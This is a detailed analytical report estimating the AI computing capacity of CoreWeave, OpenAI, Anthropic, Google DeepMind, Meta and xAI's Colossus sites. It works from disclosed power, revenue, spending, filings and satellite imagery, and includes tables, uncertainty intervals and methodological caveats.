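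For 2025 Epoch AI has to work from power alone. CoreWeave added 60, 50, 120 and 260 MW in the four quarters, 490 MW in all. The number of chips this represents depends on the models, because Epoch AI assigns 1,472 W to an H100 or H200, 2,080 W to a B200 and 2,258 W to a B300. (The B200 and B300 are the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.)

Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave bought these models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. If the mix were, for example, 20% H100s and H200s, 30% B200s and 50% B300s, the average GPU would need about 2,047 W, and the 260 MW added in the last quarter would power about 127,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, those GPUs would equal about 282,000 H100e.

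Epoch AI matches each quarter's installations to Nvidia's sales by assuming a deployment lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 for the fourth. It argues that a company adding capacity this quickly could not afford to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage. It also cites management's statement that, after delays earlier in the year, CoreWeave deployed over 50,000 Grace Blackwells within weeks of gaining access to the necessary data-centre infrastructure. But chips deployed so soon after delayed infrastructure became available may already have been in storage, which would suggest a longer lag.

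Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power Blackwells need. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025. The 90% interval is 237,000 to 258,000 GPUs, or 508,000 to 556,000 H100e. The central estimates imply about 61,000 H100s and H200s combined, and 186,000 Blackwells. Adding the earlier fleet gives 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, at the end of the year.

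That interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the possibility that CoreWeave's purchases differ from the average customer's. CoreWeave tells shareholders that it is consistently first to bring new generations of hardware to market. If all 490 MW had gone to Blackwells, CoreWeave would have added about 549,000 H100e with only B300s, or 596,000 with only B200s. If it had bought only H100s, it would have added 333,000.

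Epoch AI compares its result with Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas that OpenAI uses. It estimates that Abilene has about 510,000 H100e and 590 MW of IT power, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% below Epoch AI's estimate. But Abilene has Blackwells, while more than 60% of CoreWeave's GPUs are older and less efficient, so CoreWeave's ratio should be clearly lower. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of B200s provides about 1,200 H100e, so Abilene may have had power available that its chips did not yet use. If the same was true of CoreWeave's new sites, its 2025 additions would be about 423,000 H100e and its whole fleet about 670,000, or 14% below Epoch AI's estimate.

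The method also assumes that CoreWeave retired nothing in 2025. If CoreWeave replaced old hardware with new hardware that drew the same power, the power figures would not change, and Epoch AI's calculation would miss both the removal and the purchase.

### Revenue as a check

CoreWeave's revenue should roughly match what its chips would earn at market prices. Epoch AI assumes $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell, with customers paying for 80% of the hours. It also assumes that CoreWeave switched on each quarter's new chips at a steady rate. The resulting estimate of 2025 revenue is $4.93 billion, with a 90% interval of $4.65–5.23 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.13 billion.

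This agreement is good evidence that the disclosed power was in use, but weak evidence about which chips were using it. At Epoch AI's prices, a megawatt earns about $9.5 million a year with H100s, $10.1 million with B200s and $9.3 million with B300s, so the mix of models has little effect on expected revenue. Assuming the same steady additions, CoreWeave had an average of about 521 MW active during 2025. If every chip had been an H100, expected revenue would have been $4.96 billion, almost the same as Epoch AI's result, but the year-end fleet would have been about 200,000 H100e smaller.

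The check is weaker still because more than half of the power added in 2025 arrived in the last quarter, and those chips earned only about $0.3 billion before the year ended. Miscounting them by a third would change the calculated annual revenue by about 2%, far less than the uncertainty about prices. Many of CoreWeave's contracts are also "take-or-pay", meaning customers owe a minimum whether or not they use the chips, so revenue is better evidence of capacity under contract than of how busy the chips were.

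### Chips in inventory

The 781,000 H100e figure covers only the chips that Epoch AI believes were deployed. CoreWeave probably also owned chips that were waiting for power, and Epoch AI estimated their number from the company's plans for early 2026. Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add 145–200 MW in the first quarter and assumed that the company already held the chips for the first five weeks, about 40% of the quarter's addition. Including these chips raises the fleet to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, which is 9% more than the deployed figure.

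Epoch AI gives the inventory as 79,000 GPUs, but adding these to the 497,000 deployed GPUs would make 576,000, which exceeds its total. The 79,000 figure is probably in H100e rather than GPUs. Forty per cent of 172 MW, the middle of the range, is 69 MW, enough for 31,000–33,000 Blackwells or roughly 79,000 H100e. With about 31,000 GPUs in inventory, the total would be 528,000, which is within Epoch AI's range of 507,000 to 534,000.

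### The series in 2026

Active power has since doubled. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* (2026), CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter and reached 1.5 GW, which implies about 1 GW at the end of March. The first-quarter addition was therefore about 150 MW, near the bottom of the range Epoch AI used for its inventory estimate. CoreWeave (2026) reported over 1.7 GW at the end of September and expects more than 1.85 GW by the end of the year. Its contracted power had risen to over 4.6 GW.

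If the 850 MW added in those nine months all went to B300s, CoreWeave gained about 376,000 GPUs, or 950,000 H100e. Adding that to Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 gives a total of about 1.7 million H100e. Using the Abilene ratio for the new power instead gives a total of about 1.5 million. Neither calculation accounts for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which CoreWeave began to bring online in the third quarter.

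Revenue again gives some idea of whether chips were using the new power. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives revenue for the first nine months of both years, and subtracting the known quarters gives the ones missing from the other sources. The last column is four times the quarter's revenue divided by the average of power at the start and end of the quarter.

| Quarter | Power added | Revenue | Annualised revenue per active MW |
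|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 120 MW | $1.37 billion | $10.3 million |
| Q4 2025 | 260 MW | $1.57 billion | $8.7 million |
| Q1 2026 | about 150 MW | about $2.07 billion | about $9.0 million |
| Q2 2026 | nearly 500 MW | $2.58 billion | about $8.3 million |
| Q3 2026 | over 200 MW | $3.66 billion | about $9.2 million |

Revenue per megawatt was lowest in the two quarters with the largest additions. This would happen if CoreWeave brings much of its new power online late in the quarter, or if power becomes active some time before customers start paying for the chips. Revenue per megawatt averaged about $9.8 million over the whole of 2025. At that rate, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 corresponds to about 1,050 MW in paid use, 200 MW less than the average active power.

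Price changes now make the check harder to use. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Contracts signed earlier presumably keep their old prices, so neither the 2025 rates nor the new ones would apply to the whole fleet. Applying the new rates to every chip would underestimate the number of chips behind the revenue.

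### What CoreWeave discloses about older chips

The annual report contains no sign of large retirements. In his letter to shareholders, chief executive Michael Intrator writes that existing chips will keep running beside new ones, "from Ampere to Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin". The Ampere generation includes the A100, which first went on sale in 2020. Intrator has an interest in saying this, because CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips and its lenders need to believe that the chips will keep bringing in revenue.

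Rental prices give his claim some further support, though these figures also come from the company. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that prices for older Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. An owner has little reason to scrap chips whose rent is rising, unless newer ones could earn much more from the same power. Epoch AI assumes no retirements in 2026 for a similar reason.

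Contract renewals will be a better test. CoreWeave's committed contracts last about five years on average, weighted by value or size, up from four a year earlier. It began offering H100s in early 2023, so if the first customers signed for around four years, many of those contracts will end in 2027. Until then, the chips are still in service partly because customers committed to them when H100s were scarce.

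CoreWeave's accounts show little about disposals. The cash-flow statement has no separate line for money from selling equipment, but large sales of used GPUs would probably have been visible under other investing activities, which were a net outflow of $14 million in 2025. On the balance sheet, property and equipment, after depreciation, stood at $11.9 billion at the start of 2025. Cash purchases added $10.3 billion, unpaid bills for equipment rose by another $10.3 billion, and depreciation and amortisation removed about $2.5 billion. The expected year-end balance is therefore roughly $30.0 billion, slightly below the $30.6 billion that CoreWeave reported, so there is no obvious shortfall that large disposals would explain.

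But retired chips may have almost no book value. If the 8,500 GPUs that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave retired in 2023 had a book value of $5,000 each, removing them would have reduced assets by only $43 million, too little to notice in a calculation this rough. The useful life that CoreWeave chooses for its chips determines how fast their book value falls, but not when they leave service.

### The most useful missing figure

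A count of operating GPUs by model at each year-end would reduce the uncertainty more than any other single disclosure. It would show the mix of chips bought in 2025, which could change the estimate by tens of thousands of H100e, and whether all the active power had chips connected to it, which could change the total by about 110,000 H100e if Abilene is representative.

The same count would show most retirements of older generations. Once CoreWeave has stopped buying A100s, any fall in their number must come from retirements or sales. For models it still buys, the count would show only the net change, because a new B200 that replaces a failed one leaves the number the same. A figure for retirements alone would help less for now, because even losing the entire 2022 fleet would have removed at most about 5,300 H100e, less than 1% of the capacity Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025.

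## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent their compute

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, their capacity changes mainly when their contracts change. A contract can start, grow, lapse or pass to another customer while the same machines keep running. An account for CoreWeave therefore tracks chips entering and leaving its data centres, while an account for one of its customers tracks when that customer gains or loses the use of them.

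### What "added" and "retired" mean for a renter

| Event | Developer's account | World total |
|---|---|---|
| A contract starts in a newly built data centre | gross addition | rises |
| The developer takes over chips that another user had | transfer in | unchanged |
| A contract lapses and the chips go to another customer | transfer out | unchanged |
| The cloud company swaps old chips for new ones under the same contract | retirement and gross addition | changes by the difference |
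| The developer moves chips from research to serving users | repurposing, no change | unchanged |

Swaps are the hardest of these to detect from outside, because replacing the chips doesn't change a contract for a fixed amount of power.

Probably few rental contracts have lapsed so far. Epoch AI cites a source that describes five-year cloud contracts as typical, and assumes that OpenAI keeps chips for several years once it starts renting them. Under a five-year contract, capacity that OpenAI first rented in 2023 would stay in its fleet until about 2028. Some newer contracts are easier to end. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in early 2027, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

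Transfers also let a renter's compute grow faster than the world's stock of chips, but only for a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's operating capacity and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the industry produces chips.

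### OpenAI's capacity from its disclosed power

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity at the end of three years: 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. It therefore added a net 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025. No other leading developer has published such a series, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Rounding makes the early figures less exact than they look. If each one could be off by up to 50 MW, OpenAI's power grew between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024, and between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold in 2025. Both ranges fit the common summary that OpenAI tripled its power each year, but the growth in 2024 is much less certain.

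To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI first adjusts the 1.9 GW for rounding, errors in OpenAI's own total and a 10% chance that it includes cooling, which gives a median of 1.95 GW of IT power. It then estimates the number of chips from each year's new power, much as it does for CoreWeave, by assuming that OpenAI's fleet gained Nvidia's models in the proportions Nvidia had recently been selling them.

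| End of year | Disclosed power | Epoch AI's median | H100e per disclosed MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 520 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | about 920 |

The 90% interval for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The last column rises because newer chips do more work per watt. The capacity added in 2025 averages about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 690 for H100s and 1,210 for Blackwell GB200s, so roughly two-thirds of the added power must have gone to Blackwells in Epoch AI's model.

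If the 1.9 GW did include cooling, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. The estimate could instead be too low if OpenAI's suppliers replaced old chips. If they had refitted all the 0.2 GW from 2023 with GB200s by the end of 2025, the disclosed power would be the same, but that part of the fleet would have grown from 103,000 to about 242,000 H100e, raising OpenAI's total by 8%.

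### The estimate from spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's spending pays for an average amount of capacity over the year, so Epoch AI has to estimate the rate of spending on 31 December:

capacity in H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew smoothly, the annual rate was about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. At those spending rates, this works out to about $2.30 per H100e-hour in 2024 and $1.70 in 2025.

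The two methods give similar estimates for 2025, 1.64 and 1.74 million H100e. For 2024, the spending estimate is almost a third higher than the power estimate. Older contracts could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 on a one-year rental contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices for most of its fleet at the end of 2024, its $10.2 billion a year would have paid for about 390,000 H100e, almost exactly the power estimate.

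Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power at each year-end, whereas the spending model depends on how spending rose within the year. The power model also has the narrower interval for both years.

### An interval for the net addition

The net addition for 2025 is 1.36 million H100e by the power method and 1.13 million by the spending method. The methods differ by only 6% on the closing stock but by 16% on the addition, because the spending method has a higher opening stock and a lower closing stock, both of which lower its addition. Over the year, the stock grew 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

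Epoch AI's intervals describe the two stocks, and the addition needs an interval of its own. Subtracting the highest opening stock from the lowest closing stock, and the reverse, gives 0.77 to 1.91 million by the power method. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because it requires both stocks to be at opposite extremes at once. If the errors in the two stocks are independent, a better approximation is:

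lower bound = net addition − √(a² + b²)

Here *a* is the distance from the closing stock's median down to its lower bound, and *b* is the distance from the opening stock's median up to its upper bound. For the power method these are 0.49 and 0.10 million, so the lower bound is 0.86 million. The upper bound uses the opposite distances. If the errors instead move together, so that a model that overestimates one year's stock also overestimates the next year's, the low closing stock should be paired with the low opening stock, and the high closing stock with the high opening stock.

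| Method | Net addition, 2025 | Interval if errors are independent | Interval if errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.36 million H100e | 0.86–1.82 million | 0.97–1.71 million |
| Spending | 1.13 million H100e | 0.57–1.93 million | 0.84–1.64 million |

The last column is probably more accurate for the power method, because a mistake about whether the figures include cooling, or about how much power a server needs, would affect both years in the same direction. For spending, the errors may move in opposite directions. If OpenAI's spending rose late in 2025, the rate was lower than assumed at the start of the year and higher at the end, and both errors make the true addition larger than the estimate. The spending interval should therefore be at least as wide as the one that assumes independent errors. Either way, the two methods are compatible, since the 16% gap between their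 medians is well within the uncertainty of each.

### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for its power capacity. The usual estimate, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had reason to show them that it was ahead, so any bias is more likely to make Anthropic's figure too low than too high. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW to allow for error in either direction.

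Anthropic's power capacity is harder to convert into H100e than OpenAI's because its fleet combines Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used about 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the other chips averaged 977. The result is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

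Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. Together the sites suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, which is consistent with the roughly 540,000 H100e of Trainium2 in Epoch AI's model. But Epoch AI chose the Trainium2 share partly from the size of Rainier, so the two figures are not independent. There is no similar evidence from individual sites for the remaining 650,000 H100e of GPUs and TPUs, which make up more than half the estimate.

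Anthropic's compute looks smaller relative to OpenAI's when measured by spending rather than power. The memo puts Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's, but Epoch AI used a reported $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud computing in 2025, which is 42% of OpenAI's bill. Anthropic's draft share prospectus later put the year's compute spending at $7.33 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. That figure raises the ratio only to 45%.

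Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for it. The prospectus allows a test of the first explanation. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts about $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter. The first-quarter expense was therefore about $3.3 billion, an annual rate of about $13.4 billion. Unless spending fell in the new year, the annual rate at the end of 2025 was no higher than that.

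At $13.4 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e would cost about $1.28 per H100e-hour, a quarter less than the price implied for OpenAI. A late rise in spending therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, and Anthropic must also have paid less for its compute. That is plausible because its fleet includes so many Trainium chips and TPUs. Epoch AI derives a market range of $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025. At the middle of that range, the same money would pay for about 1.05 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's median but well within its interval.

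Subtracting Epoch AI's end-of-2024 figure of 209,000 H100e from the end-of-2025 figure of 1.19 million gives Anthropic a net addition of about 980,000 H100e for 2025. The 2024 figure is based on spending and the 2025 figure on power, so the difference includes any systematic disagreement between the two methods. Mixing the methods in the same way for OpenAI would have lowered its net addition from 1.36 million to 1.23 million. If the errors in the two figures are treated as independent, the interval for Anthropic's net addition is roughly 0.6 to 1.5 million.

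### Models served by cloud companies

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud company runs the model on its own chips, so an analyst has to decide whether to count those chips in the developer's total.

When a cloud company sells access to a developer's models, Epoch AI uses the developer's accounting to decide whether to count the chips that run them. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and did not pay for the chips, so Epoch AI excludes those chips. Anthropic records all the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute and treats the cloud company's share as an expense, so Epoch AI includes that compute.

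The amounts are uncertain. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's high estimate is 25% on top of the company's own fleet. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a reported $360 million that cloud companies received as their share of sales in 2025. It estimates that this represents about $1 billion of sales, or 20–25% of the revenue from running Claude. Because most of Anthropic's compute went to research, those sales would account for only about 10% of its compute. Epoch AI puts the cloud companies' share at 20–40% of sales. If the share was 20%, the $360 million would imply $1.8 billion of sales, and the portion of Anthropic's compute could be closer to 20%.

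Different treatment distorts the comparison between the two developers.

| Treatment of cloud-served models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch AI's estimates | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 1.5 |
| Left out for both | 1.74 million | about 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Included for both, at OpenAI's high estimate | about 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

Whether to count chips that a developer cannot redirect depends on what the figure is for. An analyst should exclude them when estimating how much research the developer could do, but include them, whoever pays for them, when estimating how much compute the world uses to run the developer's models. An analyst who assigns the chips to the developer must subtract them from the cloud company's own use.

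New contract terms can change whether chips count as a developer's, even if the chips themselves don't change. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. This weakens the case for counting the chips that run those models as OpenAI's, although they may be doing the same work as before. An analyst who counted them in 2025 but not in 2026 would record a transfer out caused only by accounting.

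### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have no public rental contracts with their parent companies. Their capacity depends on how each parent allocates compute internally, which neither parent discloses in full.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100e, based on a guess that the lab used 46% of Google's operating fleet. One piece of evidence is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts, which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development spending. OpenAI used around 900,000 H100e for research and development, and DeepMind's chips cost less to run, so DeepMind may have had as much or more. But the line also covers staff, legal costs and philanthropy.

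SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of Google's total computing capacity to DeepMind's training. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that about half its capacity went to its cloud business. Together, the two shares would leave only about 10% for consumer chatbots, search, advertising and everything else.

Uncertainty about the allocation has an even larger effect on net additions. Epoch AI estimates that Google's operating fleet grew from 960,000 to 3.42 million H100e during 2025, and DeepMind's part from 420,000 to 1.58 million, a net addition of 1.16 million. Using the ends of Epoch AI's intervals for DeepMind's share in each year, the addition would be about 360,000 if the share fell from 76% to 32%, and about 2.05 million if it rose from 25% to 67%. Such extreme shifts are unlikely, but outsiders have no series of allocation figures that would rule out smaller ones.

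Meta's lab competes for chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, which includes those systems. The recommendation systems could still have received less than half of the AI chips. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business, with some spending counted in both. The 30% not spent on AI would all count as core business, so recommendation systems would account for only the other 21% of total spending. That is 30% of the AI budget, which leaves 70% for the lab.

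Analysts speaking on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab had about 52% of the company's fleet at the end of 2025, up from 45% a year earlier. It estimates that the lab's compute grew from 248,000 H100e to 996,000 over that year, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million for the later figure. About 520,000 of the increase comes from growth in Meta's fleet with the lab's share held at 45%, 120,000 from the increase in that share, and 90,000 from rented chips. The 120,000 would be existing or new capacity that Meta directed to the lab, but this figure depends on the difference between two guesses.

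Rented chips add relatively little because most of Meta's contracts had barely started. The publicly reported contracts were worth about $7–8 billion a year, enough for perhaps 640,000 H100e at Epoch AI's assumed price, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta was actually spending about $1.1 billion a year at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts support a low figure. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the full rate under their contract.

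### Shifts between research and serving users

A developer's total capacity is also a poor measure of its research capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research capacity therefore grew more slowly than its total capacity.

Anthropic's prospectus shows the opposite change. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later.

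| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | $1.36 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | $4.73 billion |

Because spending on every use rose, Anthropic could have produced the same change by directing about 71% of its additional spending to research and internal use, without moving any existing chips from customers to research. The real movements were probably more complicated. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose how it divides that compute. A half-year average would not show daily shifts, for example if chips moved to research every night and back to customers every morning.

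These are also shares of spending, which may differ from shares of computing power. If Anthropic serves customers on chips that cost less per H100e than the chips it uses for training, serving customers takes up more than 27% of its H100e.

### Contracted and operating capacity in 2026

No public document gives OpenAI's or Anthropic's total operating capacity during 2026. Anthropic filed a public share prospectus in October, but Tom's Hardware notes that it contains no gigawatt figures. OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Most of the large numbers in circulation describe contracts, many of them for capacity that hasn't been built yet.

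OpenAI's contracts can far exceed its operating capacity. In August 2026, it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, more than five times the capacity it said it had at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Its planned compute spending also rose, from a target of about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Neither dollar figure measures operating chips. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

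Anthropic's announcements mix the two kinds of capacity, sometimes in one sentence. In April 2026 Anthropic said a new agreement with Amazon would secure up to 5 GW, with "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 coming online by the end of the year. Anthropic already used over a million Trainium2 chips, which need about 0.87 GW by Epoch AI's estimate. If "total" includes those chips, the agreement adds little more than 0.1 GW by December. If it means new capacity, the agreement adds nearly 1 GW. In *SpaceX*, Heffernan (2026) reports that Epoch AI's database showed 910 MW operating at Project Rainier's Indiana campus in October, up from just over 600 MW in late 2025. This does not settle the question, because Anthropic also uses Trainium chips elsewhere.

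Tracking rented capacity requires knowing when it comes online as well as how large it is. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google covered up to a million TPUs, and Anthropic expected it to bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced multiple gigawatts of TPUs that will start to come online in 2027. Including these in a 2026 total would count them at least a year too early.

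The prospectus shows contracts growing much faster than operating capacity. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Leases it had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. The two measures overlap, so they cannot be added. Anthropic generally buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so much of the compute it contracted in early 2026 should start running in the first three quarters of 2027.

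Under an approach called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases some data-centre space without chips and commits to chips later. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years, but some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20, so a site could go through four sets of chips under one power contract. Each replacement would be both a retirement and a gross addition, neither of which appears in the contracted gigawatts.

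By November, Anthropic's commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), but this figure is the better guide to how much compute Anthropic will soon be able to run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute expense at $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion a year at that rate. The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times that annual rate.

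That quarterly expense can also give a rough estimate of operating capacity, but half of it went on short-term compute. According to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The size of the premium is not public. Google agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour on Epoch AI's reading of the deal, so a premium of two or three times is conceivable.

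The table scales up from the first quarter of 2026, on the assumptions that $3.3 billion paid for that quarter's 1.19 million H100e (Epoch AI's estimate) and that Anthropic bought no short-term compute before July.

| Short-term price relative to multi-year price | Average capacity, third quarter | Growth since second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.6 million H100e | 79% |
| Twice as high | 2.7 million H100e | 34% |
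| Three times as high | 2.4 million H100e | 19% |

An analyst who ignored the premium could overstate Anthropic's capacity by 50% and its growth in the quarter by a factor of four. At around 1,000 H100e per megawatt, estimates of Anthropic's capacity range from 2.4 to 3.6 GW. Anthropic would have to add at least 1.4 GW to its third-quarter average to reach the forecast 5 GW by the end of December.

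A developer's short-term capacity can also drop quickly. If Anthropic lets those contracts lapse as its cheaper capacity arrives in 2027, its account will show a large transfer out, and other customers can rent the same chips the next day.

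## xAI's Colossus data centres: capacity measured from outside

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are groups of data-centre buildings in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built them to train and run its Grok models. SpaceX later acquired xAI, and the AI lab is now called SpaceXAI. Outsiders had to estimate the sites' capacity from satellite images, permits and Musk's posts until May 2026, when SpaceX filed its S-1, the registration document for its share sale. The S-1 contains chip counts and power figures for Colossus 2 that can be used to check those estimates.

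### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building limits how many chips can run inside. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit in high-resolution satellite images and counts the units and their fans. It estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then calculates:

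IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch's researchers then use the power per chip to calculate the number of chips, as in the CoreWeave estimate. When they already know the number of chips, they run the calculation in reverse, which they consider more reliable.

Colossus 2's power has been estimated from both its cooling equipment and company figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site, records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX's S-1 later put the first group of chips at about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power". That is about 1,910 W per GPU, close to a GB200 server's power divided by its number of GPUs, so Epoch AI added 14% for switches and other equipment. This gave 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100e.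 The chiller estimate was 16% below that power figure.

Product specifications imply that a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were almost exact at the two sites where it learned the real cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were 77–118% of a reference figure, such as one derived from a chip count. But it had adjusted the model to fit those references, so errors at new sites are probably larger. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 340 MW, that is a range of 243 to 476 MW.

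Misidentifying the equipment can cause a worse error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so its model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Even a good power estimate can give the wrong computing capacity if the assumed chips are wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, includes a revision to the estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, in November 2026. The estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because the researchers had changed their assumption about which chips were inside.

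### What each kind of evidence can show

Satellite images are most useful for dating construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent and sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less, and the profiles of Colossus 1 and 2 list only five high-resolution images each. Some buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside, including those of Amazon's standard design, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its readings harder for others to reproduce.

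Permits show what a developer plans to build. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, so generator capacity can be used to estimate the site's total power, but Epoch AI finds that this method is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. Plans also change after a permit is issued.

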